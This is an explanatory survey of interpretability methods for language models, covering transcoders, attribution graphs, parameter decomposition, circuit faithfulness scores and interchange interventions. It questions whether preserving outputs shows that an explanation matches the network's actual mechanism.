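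The red square also shows that training a dictionary to preserve outputs doesn't ensure that its entries match the features later layers use. Suppose a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles by adding a color direction to a shape direction, and later layers use color and shape separately. A dictionary with one entry for each color and each shape needs two active features per object, while a dictionary with one entry for each combination needs only one. Both rebuild the activation exactly and therefore preserve the output exactly, so the sparsity penalty favors the combinations under either objective. The preference can reverse when there are many colors and shapes, because the dictionary may not have room for every combination. For example, 100 colors and 100 shapes make 10,000 combinations but only 200 separate entries. This reversal depends on the size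 of the dictionary, not on how the later layers work.

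## Can a replacement layer give the right outputs by the wrong method?

A feature dictionary describes what an activation contains at one point in the network, but not how the network computes one activation from another. Researchers study this computation by training simpler, more readable stand-ins for parts of the network.

### What a transcoder matches

In each transformer layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. An MLP multiplies its input x by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear step makes it hard to trace how a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it, because the effect depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output y from x. It has the same encoder and decoder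 as an SAE, but an SAE at the same place would take y as input and reconstruct it. Training minimizes ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction, plus a sparsity penalty. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, accuracy and readability.

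This training matches outputs if we are explaining the MLP alone, and activations if we are explaining the whole network. The squared error measures behavioral fidelity to the MLP, because y is the MLP's output, but it measures representational fidelity to the network, where y is an internal activation. A transcoder therefore has the weaknesses of both standards. A low error doesn't guarantee that ŷ preserves what later layers use, or that the transcoder computes y the way the MLP does.

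Olah thinks researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE with badly chosen features may make the network's computation hard to follow, but it still validly describes what the activation contains. A transcoder, however, can have readable features and a low error and still be wrong about the computation.

### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each entry in its input. Two ReLU neurons per entry do this exactly, since |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). A transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons when trained on data in which each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1.

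Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a "datapoint feature" that detects p and writes p as the output. The layer itself has no such feature and treats p like any other input. The sparsity penalty favors the datapoint feature because it handles p with one active feature, while the layer's own method needs three. Olah found that the amount of memorization depends on the product of p's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

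A version with made-up weights shows what goes wrong on new inputs. It uses only inputs without negative entries, which the layer returns unchanged. The datapoint feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it writes its value into all three output entries. The ordinary feature for the first entry is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is off at p, and the other two entries have matching features.

| First three entries of the input | Layer's output | Transcoder's output |
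|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the training data rarely contain inputs like the last two, the average error stays low, so the score doesn't show the problem.

A datapoint feature can be accurate, because language models memorize some texts and a good transcoder should show this. But the training objective rewards the transcoder for memorizing whether or not the network did.

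### Matching derivatives

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, raising x₁ in the real layer raises the first output and no other. In the made-up transcoder it strengthens the datapoint feature, which raises all three. The outputs at p agree exactly, but the Jacobians differ in six of the nine places that concern these entries. Olah therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

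‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Both matrices would take a lot of compute to calculate in full, but multiplying each by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three entries stayed slightly distorted.

This may work more widely because of how a ReLU layer's Jacobian depends on its weights. The Jacobian is the sum, over the layer's active neurons, of the product of each neuron's output and input weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. Comparing Jacobians is therefore a way to compare weights while ignoring these arbitrary differences.

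Olah calls the work very preliminary and points out two difficulties. A transcoder can artificially improve its Jacobian match by adding features with large weights and very negative offsets. These features change the derivatives but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains small traces of those other features, and a good explanation should leave them out.

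A Jacobian describes the input–output function close to a given input, so matching Jacobians extends a behavioral test from single inputs to the inputs around them. This exposes the datapoint feature, but it can't distinguish two procedures that compute the same function everywhere, because their Jacobians are also the same.

### Replacing every MLP at once

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) scaled the approach up to whole language models. It used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model.

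The largest transcoder trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's top next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, modest errors in each layer add up, partly because later features receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

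Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* 98.7% agreement on the top token for a small Qwen-3 model given prompts about storing and recalling facts. But removing the ten main features they had traced for extracting facts changed the probability of the model's answer barely more than removing random features did. Evidently, a replacement model can match nearly all the outputs without helping researchers find features that matter.

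To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They copy the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run on that prompt, and add error terms to correct the transcoder's predictions. The local model then reproduces every activation and output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The exact match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms would produce it however bad the transcoder was.

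An attribution graph shows how influence flows through the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The value of an edge from one feature to another is the source feature's strength times a fixed weight, and the values of a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so influence can't be traced back past them.

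Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph is readable. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from sources other than errors. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. Some graphs are much less readable. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capitals, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

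A graph that copies the model's attention patterns also doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. For a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph shows the model answering "B" because it attended to "B", but not how it picked out the option with the right year.

### Does the real model respond as the graph predicts?

The local replacement model is built to match the original model's outputs, so researchers have to perturb the original model to test whether both use the same method. They strengthen or suppress a feature in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

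For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is still about the right size and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But suppressing the features for the 9 changed the answer to 91, whereas 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

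In a broader test, the researchers removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with attention held fixed, a feature's direct effect on another follows from fixed weights, so an experiment is almost bound to confirm it. Only the indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, really test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers also often had to push features to negative values to get a clear effect, and they typically reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

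The most demanding test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so higher representational fidelity did not bring higher mechanistic fidelity in this case.

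### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out a step that the network takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer checks whether both are true.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had four first-layer features, one for each input combination that makes the expression true, and these wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer learned the two steps correctly. Training with a sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because the penalty increases only slightly when an already active feature also writes to another layer.

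The training data included every valid input, so testing on those inputs can't reveal this mistake. An intervention such as cutting the connection between the two layers can, because it breaks the network, whereas in the transcoder's version the second layer doesn't depend on the first.

In the discussion of the work, one reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. That standard is reasonable for predicting outputs, but it is not enough to tell whether a model works through a math problem or looks up the answer.

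The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, a cross-layer transcoder traced nearly all the influence on the output to features in the first two layers, while per-layer transcoders spread it evenly across the layers. They also differed on how the model completes the MIT software license with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorization, but the per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features turned "sell" into "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented license. This favors the per-layer account, but the researchers acknowledge that the model may be using a lookup table.

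### A language model with known features

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a small language model whose units are known, to make disputes like this easier to settle. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to its output. Every neuron has a key vector, which determines what activates it, and a value vector, which it adds to the output. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of sum that SAEs and transcoders are designed to find.

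The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. For every true value vector they found the closest learned direction and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Method | Normalized squared error | Average similarity to the true value vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE (decoder directions) | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder (output directions) | 0.010 | 0.709 |

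The SAE had the easier task, since it received the vector it had to rebuild. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this made it do worse, because it could find convenient directions that had little to do with the neurons, while the transcoder had to reproduce how the output depends on the input. The transcoder's advantage doesn't seem to depend on having the same form as the MLP, since it also did better with the wrong number of active features and with two other sparsity designs, which break that resemblance.

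The testbed is good at exposing failure. The SAE's directions are mostly far from the true ones, even though its assumptions hold exactly here and its error is under 4%. This matches the earlier results on artificial activations. The transcoder succeeds only partially, since its cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, although the best of 8,192 random directions would reach only about 0.24. The ranking may not carry over to ordinary models, which aren't limited to eight active neurons and may not have such clean units.

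### Building the explanation from the network's own weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of using a replacement layer. Researchers at Apollo Research, and later at the interpretability company Goodfire, have developed it since *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They look for simple components that add up to the network's parameters. The network should need as few of them as possible for any given input.

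Including all the components reproduces the network exactly, but an explanation of one input includes only a few, and the fact that all the components add up to the real weights guarantees nothing about those few. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how bad such an explanation can be. In its example, each training input has its own component, which gives the right output on that input and is marked as unimportant on every other. One last component cancels the surplus, so that the total equals the real weights. Each explanation needs only one component and gives exactly the right output, but the whole is a lookup table, like Olah's datapoint feature, even though its weights add up correctly.

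Their solution is to require that the supposedly unimportant components make no difference in any combination, whether fully removed, partly removed or left in. For example, the real weights of the three-number network write 0.1v into h₂, and the output is 10h₂ + h₃. Suppose a decomposition adds a false component that writes v into h₃ and another that cancels it. The components still sum to the real weights, and the false component alone gives the correct output, v. But keeping both the real and false components while removing the canceling one gives 2v, so the decomposition fails the test.

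Nobody can try every combination, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the method, sampled them at random. Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversary, an optimization procedure that searches for the combination that changes the output most, as measured by KL divergence from the original outputs. The method therefore still relies on behavioral fidelity, but requires it of many altered versions of the network.

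They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 components in use, of which 205 were needed on average at each position. With all of them, cross-entropy was 2.72 nats, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the needed ones, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training.

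The adversary did far more damage, with a KL divergence of 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Giving every token the same probability would give at most 10.8. Some combinations of "unimportant" components can therefore change the output greatly, and the replacement could still be using the wrong method. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny, accidental effects from many components that play no real part. They suggest requiring robustness to the changes that researchers are likely to make in practice, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

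A transcoder can contain features that the original architecture could not compute. Parameter decomposition removes this source of error because the original architecture can run any set of weight components. But identifying the weights that matter does not explain the method. Bushnaq and colleagues connect their components in attribution graphs, which show how strongly one component influences another but not what function relates them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without running the model, and the researchers have only begun to study how the components combine inside the MLP's nonlinear neurons.

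## What does a circuit's faithfulness score measure?

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think perform a particular task. Unlike a transcoder, it can't contain an operation that the network lacks, but it can leave out operations that the network uses. Researchers usually check for omissions by ablating everything outside the circuit, replacing those activations with uninformative values. The circuit's faithfulness score measures how much of the network's performance on the task remains.

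### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They gave the model unfinished sentences whose next word is a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI), since Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average than the other name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases.

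To find the components responsible, Wang and colleagues needed similar prompts without the information that determines the answer. They filled the same sentence templates with three different names. In "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", for example, neither Anna nor Tom is the obvious answer. Researchers call the original prompts clean and the altered ones corrupted.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output. For each of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between token positions, they ran the model on a clean prompt but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a corrupted prompt. If the logit difference fell, the head had been increasing it. They next looked for heads that influenced those heads, and continued in this way towards the input. The three main groups they found are duplicate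 token heads, which detect that "John" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads, which use this signal to steer later heads away from "John", and name mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output. With the supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads.

### From logits to a score

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept each of its heads only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. They replaced all other head outputs with averages over corrupted prompts from the same template. Averages over clean prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every clean prompt repeats one. The researchers left the MLPs in place.

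Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the resulting score, called logit difference recovered, as

[F(correct) − F(incorrect)] / [M(correct) − M(incorrect)] × 100%

where M stands for the logits of the full model and F for those of the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 11, a difference of 4. If the ablated model gives them 12.5 and 9, the difference is 3.5 and the score is 87.5%. The score would be the same if the ablated model's most likely next word were "the", because only the gap between the two names counts. Wang's circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's average difference of 3.56, for a score of 87%.

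The score measures behavioral fidelity while components outside the circuit are ablated. The heads in the circuit compute their outputs as usual, but some of their inputs come from ablated components, so their activations may differ from those in the intact network. The score doesn't measure whether they do. A high score means that the circuit can produce the preference for "Mary" under these conditions, but the intact network may produce it partly by other means.

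### Six choices behind the number

Miller and colleagues identified six choices that define an ablation. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Main options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| Which parts to ablate | Nodes (a component's whole output), edges (single connections), branches (whole paths from input to output) | Nodes |
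| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, the activation from another prompt | An average |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Remove clean activations from a clean run, or restore them in a corrupted run | Remove |
| What to intervene on | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The last two choices determine what counts as success. A good circuit preserves performance when researchers ablate everything outside it in a clean run, but performance should collapse when they ablate the circuit itself.

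Miller and colleagues varied three of the choices for the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and with specific token positions the median was well over 100%. This version is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, because they described their circuit as particular connections at particular positions. It is also stricter than node ablation, which lets every head in the circuit keep all its outgoing connections, including ones the circuit doesn't list. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that this can make a circuit look better than it is. The stricter test gave the higher score here, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better circuit.

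When Miller and colleagues ablated nodes, resampling, which replaces an activation with the one from a corrupted prompt, gave lower scores than replacing it with an average. The difference was not significant when they ablated edges. Ignoring token positions also lowered the score, while averaging over more corrupted prompts raised it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a new set of prompts, the circuit of the same 26 heads scored 95.6% with averages, 64.4% with resampling and 90.6% with constants trained to keep the outputs close to the full model's.

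This is partly because different replacement values remove different information. In one task Miller and colleagues studied, the model has to identify which of three sports a player plays. When everything is ablated with average values, the model guesses and is right about 33% of the time. When the values are resampled from another prompt, it is right 0% of the time, because that prompt is always about a player of a different sport and so supplies a wrong answer.

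The choice of ablation can change which components belong in a circuit. In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one connection carries only the position of each token. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resampling preserves the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit can omit the connection. Earlier researchers tested three automated discovery methods that used resampling, but compared the results with the circuit needed under zero ablation, and all three methods seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit needed under resampling, all three could recover it perfectly.

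Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a circuit that is also supposed to work out that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits one that only has to pick the right name. This explains why different replacement values give different scores, but it doesn't justify every discrepancy. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of edges, Miller and colleagues hold that the test should ablate edges.

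### Scores above 100%

Suppose some components add 6 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, which gives the full model a difference of 4. A circuit with all the helpful components and none of the opposing ones has a difference of 6 and scores 150%. A circuit that also drops a third of the helpful contribution has a difference of 4 and scores 100%, because the two omissions cancel out.

Wang and colleagues found opposing components in GPT-2 small, including two "negative name mover" heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

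Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report a circuit with an extreme score of 3.48, or 348% of the full model's value. They studied how the small model Pythia-70m handles beginnings such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma can follow if the bill is what the politician signed, and "was" can follow if the bill starts a new clause. They scored their circuit of 65 SAE features on the logit difference between these two continuations. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit probably lacked many important features that push the other way. As they added weaker features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, and it took many hundreds of features to get close. Their formula may also have raised the score, since it averages the ratios for individual prompts, and a prompt on which the full model has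 almost no preference can produce an enormous ratio.

The circuit's score was far from 100%, so it poorly reproduced how strongly the model prefers one reading, but it contained features that affect that preference. Hanna and Mueller had labeled some of the circuit's features as detectors of subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Adjusting these features reversed the model's preference, while adjusting the same number of random features had no effect.

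### What averaging hides

The score can change a lot depending on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average the differences first, the score is 2/2.05, or about 98%. If we divide first, the ratios are 75% and 1,000%, and their average is about 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent.

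Averaging first avoids these outliers but lets opposite errors cancel. If the full model's difference is 4 on both prompts and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other, the score is 100%, even though the circuit is off by 4 on each prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between individual IOI prompts and differed consistently depending on which name came first. Circuits can also do much worse on a small variation of the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found automatically on two-person IOI prompts scored 7% on those prompts and −62% on prompts with three people.

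The average is least informative about rare behavior. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so a circuit can differ from the model on all of them with little effect on its score. Zhang and colleagues checked these prompts separately. In the test where the 26 heads scored 95.6%, the circuit matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. It gave the correct name on the other 84.8%, so in this respect it describes how to do the task better than it describes what GPT-2 small does.

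With resampling, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors, even though its score was lower, at 64.4%. Some of these matches are probably luck, because the circuit also disagreed with the model on about 9% of the prompts the model got right. There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that errs more often will match more of the model's errors by chance.

To find what the circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues then added 63 head-position pairs. On fresh prompts, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3%. Agreement on the prompts the model got right fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would carry for "snack", the circuit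 returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The type of object affects which name GPT-2 small picks, even though it is irrelevant to the grammar, and the original circuit had no route for this information.

### Backups, completeness and minimality

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over the copying. These backup name mover heads don't normally do this copying, so a circuit can omit them and still get a high faithfulness score.

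Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that contains two identical subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C₁ alone has a perfect faithfulness score but is only half the explanation. They therefore add a requirement called completeness. If F is the average logit difference, M the model and C the circuit, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K of components from the circuit. Taking K to be the whole of C₁ exposes the omission, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model carries on with C₂.

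Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit should contain no unnecessary components. For every component, there must be some set K of other components such that removing the component makes a clear difference after K has been removed. This definition lets the circuit include backup components, which matter only after something else has failed.

The 26-head circuit did reasonably well on minimality, since every head had an effect of at least 1% of the model's original logit difference. It also did well on completeness when Wang and colleagues chose K, the set of heads to remove, at random or removed a whole group of heads. But when they searched for the K that would produce the largest gap between circuit and model, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

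A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would therefore have preferred the simpler circuit. The random and group removals showed that it was less complete, although the search for the worst K found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Some later work uses "completeness" for an easier test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the circuit and checks whether performance falls as far as when the entire network is ablated. This test would catch the omission of C₂, but it only considers the case where K is the whole circuit, whereas Wang's definition covers every subset.

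Backups also make circuits harder to find. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the IOI logit difference depended on each group of heads. Patching the main name movers alone had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, so the backups looked more important. The researchers then repeated the test while holding sampled sets of later components at their normal values so that they could not compensate. The main name movers now had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

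### What the benchmarks reward

Researchers had been using faithfulness scores for two different purposes. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted everything that affects its performance, including components that hurt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, give each purpose its own metric. Both start from a score that subtracts the performance of the empty circuit ∅, in which everything is ablated:

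f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here N is the full network and m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt. A discovery method produces circuits of different sizes, starting at 0.1% of the network's connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. A method whose circuits scored 150% at every size would have a CPR of 1.5, which looks excellent, but a CMD of 0.5, which is poor.

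The two metrics can favor very different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists results for EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, one version has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single curve can average 3.20 and stay that close to 1, so the two figures must describe different selections of connections.

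*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later beat the runner-up on CPR by between 46% and 343%, depending on the model and task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of its CPR advantage over their own method came from scores above 100%. Across twelve combinations of model and task, its CMD, for which lower is better, averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their method. They were comparing a rival with their own work, and they acknowledge that the rival's small circuits recovered performance sooner. Scores above 100% are also fine if the aim is to find helpful components, but Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining what a network does, including behavior nobody wants.

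For one part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to carry out IOI with a specified circuit, so the correct answer was known. They then measured how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Edge activation patching, which measures the exact effect of ablating each connection separately, scored 0.28, although on IOI in GPT-2 small it had the best CMD of all the baselines, 0.02. These are different models, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that they used too few examples for this slow method. Even so, a method that preserved one model's outputs well did not find the right connections in another.

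Measuring distance over the whole output distribution doesn't remove the problem. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four automated methods. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, KL divergence favored the circuit that agreed less often with the intact model's answers on new prompts. They measured this agreement under ablation too, so the result doesn't establish which circuit is closer to the real mechanism, but it does show that two sensible ways of comparing outputs often disagree about which is better. The ablation itself seems to cause some of the disagreement, because restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed the preference in 96 of 100 persistent cases they picked out.

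### Why researchers use output scores anyway

A faithfulness score takes little compute because it only requires running the ablated model on a set of prompts. Stricter tests quickly become impractical. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness on only a sample of them. Causal scrubbing, which also tests claims about what the components do, can require a separate ablation for every path through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

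The scores are also comparable if everyone calculates them the same way. MIB fixes the prompts and their corrupted versions, and keeps a private test set with names that don't appear in the public data. This deals with much of the practical problem that Miller and colleagues raised, because every method is tested with the same ablation, but it doesn't make that ablation the right choice. Methods that used corrupted prompts to find circuits did best on MIB, which Mueller and colleagues expected because the benchmark tests circuits with the same kind of ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports results under several kinds of ablation.

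The strongest argument for these scores is that they are tied to a stated task. Researchers can measure how much of the preference for Mary over John survives when only the circuit's heads receive the relevant information. The broader question of whether the circuit is how the model works depends on a level of detail that people rarely specify. A low score is also useful because it shows that the circuit can't do the task on its own under that ablation.

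A circuit with a good score can also suggest predictions that researchers can test on the intact model. The IOI circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, as in "Mary had a good day", and GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without it. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, but the result can't be an artifact of ablation.

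## Does testing the intermediate steps settle which explanation is right?

A faithfulness score shows whether a set of components can do a task, but not what each component computes. To test that, researchers can take an internal state from the network's run on one input, insert it into the run on another, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This is the most direct test of mechanistic fidelity so far, because it concerns cause and effect inside the network.

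### Swapping an intermediate sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One explanation is that it first computes x + y at some location L and then adds z. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this example to explain their test, the interchange intervention:

1. Run the explanation on a base input, (1, 2, 3). Its intermediate sum is 3 and its answer is 6.
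2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The intermediate sum is now 9.
3. Put the 9 into the base run. The explanation now predicts 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same in the network, by copying the activation at L from the source run into the base run, and see whether the output is 12.

If the two agree for every pair of inputs, the activation at L plays the causal role of x + y. If the same holds for the location that stores z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description in which every intervention has a counterpart inside the network.

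One pair of inputs isn't enough. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than the matching number in (1, 2, 3), so a network that stored x + z or y + z at L would also answer 12. The source input (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

| Quantity stored at L | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x | 9 |
| x + y | 13 |
| x + z | 15 |
| y + z | 16 |
| x + y + z | 19 |

Researchers measure how often the network and the algorithm agree across swaps, and call this share interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues contrast this method with probing, which means training a small model to predict a quantity from the activations. A probe can find a quantity that the network never uses, but swapping an unused quantity does not change the output.

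A network may also spread a quantity over many neurons, so researchers often rotate the activation's coordinates and swap only some of the new ones. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions. Researchers then use that match as evidence, although they trained the rotation to produce it.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran this search on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers, x, y and z, perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. At layer 11, they could swap only the total. Between those layers, no partial sum fit all the swaps, but x + y fit best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at y can't depend on z.

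The hypothesis that a layer holds x + y + z had perfect accuracy at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. This is because swapping everything that affects the answer always produces the source input's answer. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that accuracy has to be weighed against how detailed a hypothesis is. They combine several algorithms and let the input determine which one applies, with no intermediate steps specified for some inputs. Covering more inputs with a detailed algorithm then reduces accuracy somewhat.

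### Making every swap the explanation allows

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety research group, tests for the absence of change. It makes all the swaps that should leave the output alone if the explanation is right, and makes them at the same time. For the explanation that the network computes x + y and then adds z, one round on the input (1, 2, 3) might go like this:

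1. Choose a random input with the same x + y, such as (2, 1, 8), to supply the activation at L. Choose another with the same z, such as (7, 5, 3), to supply the location that stores z.
2. Rebuild the activation at L in the same way. Take x = 2 from one random input and y = 1 from another. The explanation implies that L doesn't depend on z, so take z from any input at all.
3. Run the rest of the network on these mixed activations and compare the output with 6.

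If L also carried information about z, the random z in step 2 would disrupt the network's answer. Researchers repeat the procedure many times and measure how much of its performance the network retains. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a similar recursive version of the interchange intervention, in which the inserted state can itself come from a run with swapped states.

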